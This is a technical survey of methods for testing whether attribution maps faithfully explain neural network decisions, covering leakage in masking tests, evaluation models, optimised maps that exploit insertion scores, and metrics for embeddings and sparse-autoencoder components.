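Using the adapted classifier in place of the original removes the gap between the model tested and the model in use. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) proposes this for text. It fine-tunes the language model RoBERTa with random words masked and reports no loss of performance on 16 datasets. Anyone who deploys the resulting model can run masking tests on it without training a substitute.

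## When the shape of the mask reveals the class

Suppose a classifier decides whether the object in a photograph is on the left or the right. A faithful attribution map highlights the object, and ROAR replaces the highlighted pixels with the mean colour. This removes the object but leaves a flat patch in its place. A network retrained on these images can learn to use the patch's position, so its accuracy stays at 100% and the map gets the worst possible score.

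*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) uses this case to illustrate class leakage, in which the mask's position or shape carries information about the class that the remaining pixel values do not. A horse-shaped hole would have the same effect. Leakage counts against a map when the tester removes the top-ranked pixels first and wants accuracy to fall, but in its favour when the tester removes the lowest-ranked first and wants accuracy to hold.

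### Separating the mask from the pixels

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For an image $x$ and its class $C$ it is

$$I(x; C) = H(C) - H(C \mid x), \qquad H(C) = -\sum_c p(c) \log_2 p(c)$$

where $H(C)$ is the uncertainty about the class and $H(C \mid x)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the image is known. Two equally likely classes have an uncertainty of 1 bit, so an image that settles the class shares 1 bit with it. Mutual information also limits the accuracy of the best possible classifier. With half a bit about two equally likely classes, that accuracy must lie between 75% and 89%.

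Let $M$ be the mask and $x'$ the image after the tester has filled the hole. The information that the two together hold about the class is the same whether we count the image first or the mask first:

$$I(C; x') + I(C; M \mid x') = I(C; M) + I(C; x' \mid M)$$

Rearranging gives the identity of Rong and colleagues:

$$\underbrace{I(x'; C)}_{\text{outcome}} = \underbrace{I(C; x' \mid M)}_{\text{feature information}} + \underbrace{I(C; M)}_{\text{mask information}} - \underbrace{I(C; M \mid x')}_{\text{mitigator}}$$

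The outcome limits the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. Feature information is the information about the class that the filled image adds when the mask is already known. Mask information is what the mask provides by itself, and the mitigator is what the mask adds when the filled image is already known.

In the left-or-right example, with a background unrelated to the class, the terms in bits are as follows.

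| Replacement | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigator | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves a visible hole | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hides the hole | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In both rows, the mask's position determines the class, so the pixels add no further information. If the hole is visible, the filled image shows where the mask is, so the mitigator is 0 and a retrained network can classify perfectly. If the replacement hides the hole, the image looks like empty background, and the network can do no better than chance.

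Rong and colleagues regard feature information as the quantity that a test should measure, but it can be misleading. A useless map might highlight one background pixel on the same side as the object. Removing that pixel leaves the object in full view, yet feature information is 0 because the mask already reveals the class. A removal test should instead hide which pixels were removed. The remaining image then correctly carries 0 bits about the class for the map that finds the object and 1 bit for the useless map.

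Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on masks alone, without pixel values, to find out how much real masks reveal. The masks came from Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and three noise-averaged variants of each, all applied to CIFAR-10. The network was most accurate on masks from the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, reaching almost 80%, compared with 85% on full images and 10% for guessing. A small second network could tell almost without error which pixels had been replaced with the mean colour, so the mitigator must be close to zero. A retrained network can therefore get most of its accuracy from the mask, though the experiment does not show how much it actually relies on it.

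### Filling the hole from neighbouring pixels

The remedy is a replacement that makes the hole hard to find. Noisy linear imputation sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

When two missing pixels are neighbours, each appears in the other's equation, so the program solves all the equations together. It then adds a little random noise, because a network could otherwise learn to recognise pixels that are exact averages of their surroundings.

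For example, suppose an edge runs between two missing pixels, $a$ on the left and $b$ on the right, and the brightness is 60 everywhere to the left of the edge and 120 everywhere to the right. The equations are $a = 60 + b/6$ and $b = 90 + a/6$, so $a$ is about 77 and $b$ is about 103.

In ROAD (remove and debias), the tester removes pixels in both orders and fills the gaps using this replacement. The tester then runs the original classifier on the filled images, without retraining it, and records its accuracy.

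Rong and colleagues ranked the eight attribution methods under each procedure and calculated the rank correlations between the results.

| Rankings compared | Mean colour | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most against least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With against without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
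| With against without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

The SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients accounts for some of the change. When removed pixels were replaced with the mean colour and the classifier was retrained, this version ranked worst of the four Integrated Gradients variants if the most relevant pixels were removed first, and best if the least relevant were removed first. Leakage would produce this pattern, since this version's masks reveal the most about the class. With the new method of replacing pixels, it ranked best in both orders.

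Evaluating one attribution method took 3,903 seconds with ROAR and 33 seconds with ROAD, or 99% less. ROAD is faster only because it skips retraining, since the same test with the mean colour and no retraining took 18 seconds. There is evidence that, with ROAD's new replacement for removed pixels, skipping retraining hardly changes the ranking of attribution methods. This evidence comes mainly from CIFAR-10 and from variants of just two methods, although more than 1,000 networks trained on Food-101 gave similar results.

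Averaging over neighbours hides a hole in clear sky far better than one in fur or grass. In the example above, it turns a sharp edge into a ramp, and inside a large hole it removes all the texture. The added noise has the same strength everywhere, so it does not restore the texture. The small network used to detect filled pixels made many more mistakes than before but still found some of those pixels. Generative infilling would leave fewer traces but might restore the evidence. If the mask and the filled image both depend on the class, no replacement can make them completely independent.

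Hiding the mask also leaves other biases in place, including the preference for blurred maps that Song and colleagues found.

### Evaluation models trained on random masks

Class leakage is more severe when a network learns to produce the masks. Methods such as L2X and INVASE train a selector, which chooses the features to show, together with a predictor, which classifies the input from those features. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan et al., 2021) showed that the selector can classify the input itself and encode the class in its choice of features. On MNIST, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy while showing the predictor only one pixel of each image, which is possible because the selector can use a different pixel position for each of the ten digits. The paper also proved that if the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution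 under a penalty on the number of features shows at most one feature.

ROAR would not catch this, because its retrained network can learn the code too. Jethani and colleagues instead train a separate evaluation model, EVAL-X, on randomly masked inputs:

$$\max_q\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\log q(y \mid m(x, r))\big]$$

Here $r$ keeps each feature with probability 0.5, regardless of the input, and $m$ hides the rest. These masks carry no information about the class, so the model can't learn to predict the class from the mask. When EVAL-X classified the digits from L2X's single pixels, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 11.4%. It fell from 93.1% to 50.3% for INVASE, but only from 93.8% to 86.7% for REAL-X, a method by Jethani and colleagues that trains its own predictor on random masks. On chest X-rays of normal and enlarged hearts, accuracy for the jointly trained methods fell from at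 least 73% to between 52% and 54%, close to chance.

EVAL-X has to extrapolate when a map highlights only a few pixels. Its training masks keep each of 784 pixels with probability 0.5, which nearly always leaves between 340 and 440 of them, so its training data includes hardly any nearly empty images. Training on a wider range of mask sizes would help.

EVAL-X does not solve the left-or-right example either. If an image has a hole on the left and no object anywhere else, an ideal evaluation model would conclude that the object must have been behind the hole. Random masks keep the model from learning a selector's private code, but it can still make valid inferences from the hole's position.

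A high EVAL-X score can also have little to do with the classifier. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) used only a text classifier's predicted label for each film review to choose which words to highlight, picking those most typical of that label in the training data. EVAL-X recovered the right label from 10 such words in 83.7% of reviews and from 100 words in 92.4%, while the classifier was right on 92.5% of complete reviews. Hsia and colleagues count this as a failure to detect encoded labels. But a word like "tedious" indicates an unfavourable review, so EVAL-X correctly rates it as informative about the label, even though the classifier may not have used that word. Training the evaluation model on the classifier's outputs instead of the true labels brings the test closer to the classifier, but it still measures what the words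 predict rather than how the classifier processes them.

### Maps computed for a known class

An attribution map can reveal the class even without a trained selector. Most methods explain one class at a time and give low scores to evidence against it. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) gives the example of a patient whose discharge notes suggest a 55% chance of returning to hospital. If the explanation omits the word "denies" from "denies chest pain", the chance may appear to be 80%.

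Suppose some film reviews each contain one favourable and one unfavourable word, and are equally likely to be positive or negative. Each word alone would indicate its own label with a probability of 0.8. If the tester computes the map for the true label, the top word always agrees with that label, so the evaluation model gives the correct label a probability of 0.8, compared with 0.5 from the full text. The explanation predicts the label better than the full text does only because the tester used the true label to choose the word.

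Jethani and colleagues proved that this can happen on average over a dataset only when the map uses the true label. A map for the predicted class may still make that class look likelier than it is for particular inputs. In the photograph of a sundae, for example, covering the chocolate sauce would raise the probability of "ice cream".

To measure the effect, they trained one evaluation model on random masks for each of three medical datasets and calculated the area under the inclusion curve:

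$$\mathrm{iAUC} = \mathbb{E}_{n}\,\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\log p_{\text{eval}}(y \mid \text{top } n\% \text{ of } x)\big]$$

The datasets contained heart recordings, retinal photographs and discharge notes. The seven class-specific methods included SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients. On all three datasets, many of these methods scored better with a subset of the features than with the full input when the maps used the true label.

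An imperfect evaluation model could also cause this, for instance by handling short inputs better than long ones. Jethani and colleagues therefore included two versions of Shapley values designed to preserve the probabilities of all the classes without using the label. These can beat the full input only through estimation error. They occasionally did, but by less than the class-specific methods, which suggests that leakage caused most of the class-specific methods' advantage over the full input.

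The remedy is to compute maps for the predicted class, or for one fixed class across all inputs. With predicted classes, neither kind of method was consistently better. REAL-X narrowly beat Grad-CAM on the heart recordings (−0.068 against −0.069), while LIME slightly beat the new Shapley values on the notes (−0.614 against −0.618).

### Label leakage and feature leakage

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, turned these observations into definitions. Let $x_S$ be the features that an explanation shows and $x_{\setminus S}$ the ones it hides. There is no label leakage if knowing that the method chose $S$ does not change the probability of the label, and no feature leakage if it does not change the probabilities of the hidden values:

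$$p(y \mid x_S) = p(y \mid x_S,\, S \text{ chosen}), \qquad p(x_{\setminus S} \mid x_S) = p(x_{\setminus S} \mid x_S,\, S \text{ chosen})$$

In one example, two independent features are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the label is their sum. A selector shows the first feature if both are 1, nothing if both are 0, and the second feature otherwise. If the first feature is 1, the label would normally be equally likely to be 1 or 2. But this selector shows the first feature only when both are 1, so the hidden feature must be 1 and the label must be 2. The selector shows 0.75 features on average, yet anyone who knows its rule can always recover both features and the label.

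Oosterhuis and colleagues proved that a method avoids both kinds of leakage only if the probability of choosing a set of features depends solely on the values in that set. They know of no earlier method that guarantees this. A mask made from the top tenth of an attribution map will usually fail this condition, because a pixel's rank depends on the scores of all the others. Their method reveals features in steps and bases each choice only on the values already revealed.

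Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define encoding in essentially the same way as label leakage, and ask which metrics detect it. They subtract a penalty from the EVAL-X score to obtain a new metric, STRIPE-X:

$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[I(E_S; y \mid x_S)\big]$$

Here $E_S$ indicates whether the explanation chose the set $S$, and the penalty is zero only if there is no encoding. Puli and colleagues tested the metrics on images with four patches. A colour patch determined whether the label came from the upper or lower animal. Higher is better in every column of the table.

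| What the explanation shows | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the deciding animal | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower animal | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Only the deciding animal | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| The patch that best supports the likelier label | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| A patch whose position names the label | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |

The last three explanations encode the label. ROAR gives two of them the same score as the complete explanation. EVAL-X ranks the complete one first, but ranks two encoding explanations above the one that always shows the lower animal. STRIPE-X ranks both explanations that do not encode the label above all the others, because its penalty is large ($\alpha = 20$). This order is not always the most useful, since many users would learn more from an incomplete explanation that shows the deciding animal but omits the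 colour than from one that shows the same patch every time.

REAL-X, which had done well on EVAL-X, also encoded the label in this test. When Puli and colleagues limited it to one patch, it showed only the deciding animal on every image.

*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) extends the proofs about jointly trained selectors to any switch feature, whether the output is a class or a real number. A switch feature matters only through the range it falls in. For example, a café's profit may depend on hot chocolate sales below 20°C and iced tea sales above it. A jointly trained selector can hide the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor then learns that a missing temperature means warm weather. Accuracy does not fall, but the explanation wrongly omits the temperature on those days. Ellinson and colleagues proved that the achievable rate of such omissions is at least the probability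 of the most common range.

In their tests, the switch was equally likely to be positive or negative, so that rate was 50%. INVASE identified the switch as important in about 51% of cases, L2X in about 58%, and REAL-X and their own method, Hide&Seek, in essentially all. Hide&Seek replaces hidden features with random draws from the values they take in the dataset, so no fixed value can serve as a signal. A complete guarantee would require draws that fit the visible features, since independent draws can create unlikely combinations that a network could learn to detect. Hide&Seek still found the switch in more than 99.4% of cases when the features had correlations of up to 0.9.

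### Exposure without retraining

A classifier trained only on intact inputs cannot have learned to associate a particular method's masks with classes, so deletion, insertion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency avoid that form of leakage. However, the classifier may still recognise a goose from a grey hole with its exact outline, which would worsen the deletion score of an accurate map. Insertion, sufficiency and average gain also favour maps that leave out evidence against the class. Fine-tuning on random masks, as in F-Fidelity, makes the classifier familiar with holes without teaching it to associate masks with classes, but it does not remove either of these effects.

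A developer who controls the classifier can exploit the masks to inflate scores. Hsia and colleagues put a wrapper around a text classifier that detects whether the input is a complete review, the highlighted words alone or the text without them. It passes complete reviews to the original classifier, so the predictions and explanations stay the same. When the highlighted words are missing, it sets the probability of the predicted class to zero. On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention weights from 0.18 to 0.89. The score for randomly highlighted words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME, the best of the methods tested, had achieved without the wrapper. The trick would undermine a leaderboard on which developers submit their own classifiers along with the explanations, but it doesn't affect a tester who compares maps on an ordinary classifier.

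## Measuring the effect of masking on internal representations

A network can give the same answer to a full input and a masked one for different reasons. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* illustrates this with a small network that reads a string of digits and decides whether it contains more 8s than 1s. A search for the smallest input that preserves the answer deletes everything except a single 8. The network is right on more than 99% of test strings, so it must be counting both digits. The single 8 therefore omits nearly everything the network counted, yet it is a perfect explanation if judged only by the output. The paper uses the term hindsight bias for the mistake of concluding that the network didn't use a digit because deleting it afterwards doesn't change the answer.

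Masking can change the activations in a hidden layer without changing the output. Suppose a logit is the sum of two hidden units, one responding to a dog's face and the other to a speckled texture. The original photograph produces activations of (4, 0) and a masked version produces (0, 4). The logit is 4 both times, so deletion, insertion and every other output metric would give the same result for both images. Zhang and McMillan call this effect "pathway rerouting".

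### Comparing clean and masked activations

A tester can detect the switch by recording a layer's activations for the original image, $h$, and for the masked image, $\tilde h$. The two usual comparisons are cosine similarity and mean squared error:

$$\cos(h, \tilde h) = \frac{h \cdot \tilde h}{\lVert h \rVert\, \lVert \tilde h \rVert}, \qquad \mathrm{MSE}(h, \tilde h) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} (h_i - \tilde h_i)^2$$

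where $d$ is the number of units in the layer. The table applies them to three masked versions of the photograph with clean activations (4, 0).

| Masked activations | Logit | Cosine similarity | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 4) | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (4, 2) | 6 | 0.89 | 2 |

Both measures detect the switch to the texture unit. Cosine similarity compares only directions, so it misses the second case, in which the evidence has halved. Mean squared error gives the same value whether the original feature has weakened or a new one has appeared. It also depends on the scale of the activations, so values from different layers or networks are not comparable. Neither formula accounts for which units the rest of the network uses.

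### A map optimised for insertion

To find out what a high insertion score can hide, Zhang and McMillan built maps that maximise it directly. Their method, Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), searches for five masks, which replace 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of the image. For a replaced fraction $q$ it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha_q) = -f_t\big(\alpha_q \odot x + (1-\alpha_q)\odot R\big) + \beta\,\Big|\sum_p \alpha_q[p] - (1-q)N\Big|$$

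Here $\alpha_q$ gives each of the $N$ pixels a value between 0 (fully replaced) and 1 (fully kept), $R$ is the replacement and $f_t$ is the logit of the predicted class. The first term rewards a high logit, and the second penalises a mask that keeps too much or too little of the image.

1. Start with the mask that keeps 10% of the image, and adjust it by gradient descent for 100 steps.
2. Do the same for the mask that keeps 30%, without letting any pixel fall below its value in the smaller mask.
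3. Continue until the last mask keeps 90%.
4. Average the five masks into one attribution map, and score it with the ordinary insertion test.

On ResNet50 and 3,000 ImageNet photographs, these maps had an insertion score of 0.849, compared with 0.566 for the best of eleven established methods. On VGG16, an older convolutional network, the scores were 0.729 and 0.487.

However, the maps are hard to take seriously as explanations because they consist of scattered fragments. In a sample of 100 photographs, the largest connected patch contained on average only 2.4% of the pixels in the top fifth of the ranking. The maps' deletion score on ResNet50, 0.207, was also worse than that of any established method.

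### Switching off the channels behind the prediction

The network could still be using scattered fragments, so Zhang and McMillan tested whether the high score depends on the features that supported the original prediction. They used the channels (feature maps) of the last block before the classification head. ResNet50 has 2,048 of these channels.

1. Run the intact image and record the class probability $p_0$.
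2. Set each channel to zero in turn, and find the one whose removal lowers the probability most.
3. Leave that channel off and search for the next one. Stop when the probability is at most half of $p_0$.
4. Repeat the insertion test with all the selected channels, $S$, switched off throughout.

The result is the share of the insertion score $A$ that survives:

$$\rho = \frac{A_{-S}}{A}$$

If an insertion score of 0.60 falls to 0.24, $\rho$ is 0.4. The selection uses only the intact image, so every map for that image is scored with the same channels removed. Under the stopping rule, removing these channels cuts the intact image's probability by at least half, so $\rho$ should be roughly 0.5 or lower for a map whose masked images rely on the same channels.

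On ResNet50, $\rho$ was 0.822 for the optimised maps and between 0.382 and 0.458 for the other methods in the main comparison. On VGG16, it was 0.793 for the optimised maps, compared with 0.357 to 0.424 for the other methods. Switching off the same number of random channels on VGG16 preserved about 99.5% of the score, so the number of missing channels does not explain the drop for the other methods.

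Zhang and McMillan also tried three layers and three stopping points on VGG16, and the lowest ratio for the optimised maps (0.726) was still above the highest for any other method (0.658). But the ratios varied a great deal with these choices. Grad-CAM's ratio at the last block rose from 0.246 to 0.522 when the search stopped at three quarters of the original probability instead of one quarter, so no single value of $\rho$ separates faithful maps from unfaithful ones.

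A low ratio alone is not a reason to prefer a method. Integrated Gradients had the lowest ratio on ResNet50, at 0.335, but its insertion score was only 0.154, so there was little to survive in the first place.

A high ratio can arise without any new pathway. Suppose that with the channels off, the intact image still produces a logit of 10 for its class and 3.1 for each of the other 999 classes, giving a class probability of 0.50. If a masked image produced the same activations at twice the strength, the logits would be 20 and 6.2 (ignoring biases), and the probability would be 0.999. Nearly all of the score would remain, although the masked image used the same features in the same proportions as the intact one.

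The activation measurements suggest that this accounts for part of the result. At the last block of ResNet50, the optimised maps had a mean squared error of 1.494, far above the established methods' range of 0.491 to 0.817. Their cosine similarity was 0.592, within the established range of 0.485 to 0.709. VGG16 showed the same pattern. The optimised images therefore differ from the others more in activation strength than in direction. Rescaling the masked activations to their original length before switching off channels would help separate exaggerated features from new ones.

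### Predictions from a black image

In a third check, Zhang and McMillan replaced the photograph with an all-black image and ran the optimiser once for each of the 999 ImageNet classes that the network did not already predict. The network's top answer became the requested class for 97.1% of these classes on ResNet50 and 94.7% on VGG16.

A mask can do this because the replacement value in the test was zero after the usual preprocessing, which is the mean colour, not black. Blending the mean colour with black lets the optimiser draw a pattern in intermediate shades that the network recognises. This resembles class leakage, except that nobody has retrained the network to recognise the masks. The high insertion scores on real photographs may also come partly from patterns that the mask creates.

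The check tests the procedure that makes the maps, so it cannot show whether an individual map is valid. Zhang and McMillan report it only for versions of their own optimiser.

### A filter on the gradients

Their remedy, ClipGrad, keeps the optimiser but limits how it can change the hidden layers. At each step, the optimiser calculates a gradient $\gamma$ for every hidden activation. A negative gradient means that the optimiser would raise the activation, and a positive one that it would lower it. The main version of the filter, value matching, adds a penalty of equal size for moving away from the clean value $h$:

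$$\tilde\gamma = \gamma + |\gamma|\,\mathrm{sign}(\tilde h - h)$$

Suppose a unit has a clean activation of 3 and a masked activation of 4. If the optimiser would raise the masked activation further, with $\gamma = -2$, the penalty adds 2 and the gradient becomes zero. If it would lower the activation, with $\gamma = 2$, the penalty again adds 2 and the gradient becomes 4. The learning rate absorbs this factor of two, so in practice the filter allows changes towards the clean value and blocks changes away from it, while the network's weights stay the same.

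A looser version, inactivated binary matching, prevents increases only in units that were inactive on the original image. The table compares the results on ResNet50.

| Map | Insertion | Deletion (lower is better) | $\rho$ | MSE, last block | Cosine, last block | Classes drawn from black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.433 | 0.505 | 0.701 | not tested |
| EQO, no filter | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.822 | 1.494 | 0.592 | 97.1% |
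| EQO, looser filter | 0.626 | 0.093 | 0.458 | 0.415 | 0.757 | 0.1% |
| EQO, value matching | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.422 | 0.412 | 0.758 | 0.1% |

The insertion score falls by 0.259 with value matching and by 0.223 with the looser filter, but both still beat every established method on this network. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent convolutional network, however, value matching reached only 0.513, below Grad-CAM's 0.588.

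The close match in activations is weak evidence for the filter because the filter is designed to produce it. The surviving-score ratio and the black-image test are more independent, but they can give conflicting results. On VGG16, a one-sided filter that blocks only decreases had an ordinary ratio of 0.424 but produced 95.2% of classes from a black image. The same filter produced only 0.1% on ResNet50.

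### The original computation as a standard

All these checks treat the network's processing of the intact image as correct and penalise the map for any departure from it. But any image that is 90% grey will produce different activations from the original. A classifier that normally recognises dogs by their faces may also have a sound way of recognising them by their coats, which it uses when the face is missing. Zhang and McMillan accept that their measures can rank methods but cannot certify any of them.

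Even the ranking is coarse, because on each network the ratios of the established methods lie within about 0.08 of one another, excluding methods with low insertion scores. The ratio exposes a map built to exploit the insertion test, but it is little help in judging whether Grad-CAM or RISE is more faithful. It should be most useful for attribution methods that train on deletion and insertion scores. Extremal Perturbation, an established method that optimises a mask under tighter constraints, had an unremarkable ratio of 0.408 on ResNet50, so optimisation alone does not necessarily cause the problem.

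Setting channels to zero also creates internal states that the network may never produce. Replacing the channels with their mean values was no better, because the means added signals and could push the ratio above 1. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* also objects to zeros, because using them requires assuming that a zero vector carries no information. Its method for masking hidden states learns a separate replacement for each layer.

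The ratio is much less useful for identifying the optimised map on DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, where Zhang and McMillan masked the patch tokens that supported the prediction instead of channels. The unfiltered optimised map had a ratio of 0.453, slightly below two ordinary attribution methods, AttnLRP (0.467) and SLOC (0.462). This may be because masking a token removes everything at that position, including any pattern the optimiser has put there, while switching off a channel removes one kind of feature everywhere. The optimised map still stood out on the other checks. It produced 99.5% of classes from a black image, and its activations at the last attention layer were further from the originals than those of any other method tested.

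The exploit was demonstrated only with zeros, blur and solid colours as replacement values. More natural replacements, such as the imputation used in ROAD, might limit what the optimiser can exploit.

### Scoring maps without a class output

An encoder trained without labels turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, rather than a class score. Other programs use the embedding to group or search images. No single number in it has an obvious meaning, so a tester has to track changes in the whole embedding.

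Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, convert the embedding $f(x)$ into one number by taking its inner product with the embedding of another input:

$$g_x(\tilde x) = \langle f(x), f(\tilde x)\rangle$$

One approach holds $f(x)$ fixed and applies an existing attribution method, such as Integrated Gradients, to $g_x(x') = \langle f(x), f(x') \rangle$ as if it were a logit. Units that are strongly active on the original input therefore receive the most weight. If the attribution method is linear and complete, its scores add up to $\lVert f(x)\rVert^2$ minus a constant.

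To test the maps, they replace the top-ranked features and measure how far the embedding moves:

$$\text{latent shift} = \big\lVert f(x) - f(m\odot x + (1-m)\odot \bar x)\big\rVert$$

where $m$ marks the kept features and $\bar x$ holds the replacement values. A larger shift is better. They tried this on an encoder for handwritten digits, one for heartbeat recordings and one for the small photographs of CIFAR-10. On all three, the shift rose steeply over the first few features and then more slowly, and it was much larger than for random features. Integrated Gradients did best each time.

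The inner product can miss changes that the distance detects. Suppose an embedding is (4, 0), and removing a feature changes it to (4, 3). The inner product with the original is 16 both before and after, so the feature appears to have no effect, but the distance is 3. A map based on the inner product can therefore overlook a feature that keeps a unit at zero, and it will score worse on the latent shift as a result.

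Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), in *RELAX*, use cosine similarity instead. RELAX follows the procedure of RISE, but weights each random mask by how similar the masked embedding $\bar h$ is to the original $h$:

$$R_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_M\big[\cos(h, \bar h)\, M_{ij}\big]$$

where $M_{ij}$ is the mask's value at pixel $(i, j)$. A pixel scores highly if the embedding stays close to the original when the pixel is visible. They chose cosine similarity because earlier work had found that the direction of an embedding carries most of its meaning, because the measure has no settings to tune, and because many encoders use it in training. *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations* (2022) gives much the same reasons. The cost is that a change in length goes unnoticed.

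They also derive how many masks RELAX needs for an error below $t$ with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$:

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}$$

They use 3,000 masks and state that this keeps the error below 0.01 with 99% probability. Their formula requires about 26,500 masks for that. With 3,000, it gives an error below 0.03 at the same probability. The bound is conservative, so the actual error may be smaller.

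Wickstrøm and colleagues tested faithfulness with monotonicity, which correlates the size of the attribution scores with the uncertainty of a classifier's probability estimates. For an encoder trained with labels, RELAX scored 18.3 and three gradient methods scored 12.8 to 15.4. But the classifier was AlexNet, and the encoders were ResNet50 networks. The test therefore shows that the highlighted pixels matter to a different network, which makes it closer to a test of how informative those pixels are in general.

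### Image retrieval

In image retrieval, the similarity between embeddings is the output, since a search engine returns the images whose embeddings are closest to the query's. *A clinically motivated self-supervised approach for content-based image retrieval* (2022) applies RELAX to a system that searches CT scans of the liver. *CheXtriev* (2026) covers one anatomical region at a time in a retrieved chest X-ray and maps how much the image's cosine similarity to the query falls.

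Deletion and insertion metrics are easy to apply to internal representations. *Explainable Deep Learning Methods in Medical Image Classification* (2022) describes X-MIR, which alters the retrieved image in the order set by its attribution map and tracks the image's similarity to the query. *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence on Medical Images* (2023) reports that X-MIR measures this as cosine similarity between embeddings, on chest X-rays and photographs of skin. A fall in similarity matters to the user only if it changes the search results. For example, if the best match drops from 0.90 to 0.85 and the runner-up stays at 0.80, the same image still comes first.

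Pundy, Peer and Kleber (2025), in *Transparency Techniques for Neural Networks trained on Writer Identification and Writer Verification*, adapted these tests to networks that identify people by their handwriting. They turned black pixels white for deletion, restored them for insertion, and compared each altered snippet with its original. Each final score is the percentage of snippets on which a map did better than a random order, so 50% is no better than chance.

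Nearly all the insertion scores were above 90%, while the deletion scores for gradient-based maps ranged from 6.2% to 97.2%. On one handwriting collection, for instance, these maps scored 95.3% on insertion and 89.7% on deletion with a ResNet18, but 95.0% and 12.9% with a ResNet20, which was also less accurate. Coarser maps based on the last convolutional layer did worse than random deletion in every setting. Pundy and colleagues suggest that erasing individual pixels damages the writing more than erasing a whole area, which leaves other words for the network to use.

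They also conclude from the insertion scores that the networks need very little handwriting to identify a writer. That does not follow from a win rate, because a map can beat a random order on every snippet even if the network needs most of the ink in both cases.

### Deleting and inserting hidden components

So far the tester has removed parts of the input and observed the hidden layers. A tester can also remove parts of a hidden layer and observe the output. Individual units are awkward for this because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of a few components from a large dictionary:

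$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i a_i \mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \varepsilon$$

Each $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a fixed direction, $a_i$ is the strength of that component for the current input, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon$ is what the dictionary does not reproduce.

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, applied this to CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Their dictionary for the last transformer block has 30,000 components, at most 64 of which are active for any image. They score each component by its strength times the gradient, which estimates how far the match would fall without it:

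$$R_j = a_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j} \approx y - y\big|_{a_j = 0}$$

The Logit Lens, a popular shortcut, scores a component only by how well its direction agrees with the text. This score can be misleading because the output depends on the direction of the whole image embedding. Suppose the image embedding is (3, 4), the text embedding is (1, 0), and one component contributes (1.5, 2). The component's cosine similarity to the text is 0.6, so the Logit Lens rates it as important. Removing the component leaves (1.5, 2), which points in the same direction as the original embedding, so the image's similarity to the text stays at 0.6. The gradient correctly gives this component a score of zero.

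For the deletion test, Dreyer and colleagues took 50 images from each of 100 ImageNet classes and set the ten highest-ranked components to zero, one after another. For insertion, they started with every component at zero and restored them in order. Strength times gradient did best overall on both tests. Multiplying the Logit Lens score by the component's strength came close on deletion but often did worse on insertion. Integrated Gradients tended to do best once many components had been removed, but took several times as much computation. Ranking by strength alone did poorly, and in the larger models the strongest component sometimes contributed nothing to the match or reduced it.

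The deletion test sets components to zero, and the winning score estimates the effect of doing so, which gives it the same kind of advantage that occlusion has in a pixel-removal test. A separate experiment provides more independent support. In a version of CLIP for skin images, Dreyer and colleagues found that two of the most influential components for the class "non-melanoma" responded to red or pink backgrounds. When they added red to the images themselves, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, and accuracy on other images rose from 68.1% to 82.8%.

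Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, obtained much weaker results on a language model. They used a dictionary of 32,768 components for the eighth layer of GPT-2 Small and trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from the components whether a film review was favourable. After calculating attributions for the probes, they changed the components inside GPT-2 and recorded the difference between its logits for "wonderful" and "awful". As a control, they first passed the activations through the dictionary unchanged, so that the dictionary's own errors would not count as effects.

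SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input agreed moderately or strongly with one another when the non-linear probe was used, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. But their correlations with the size of the measured effects were only 0.20 to 0.28, and their correlations with the direction of the effects were slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement among attribution methods is not evidence that they are faithful.

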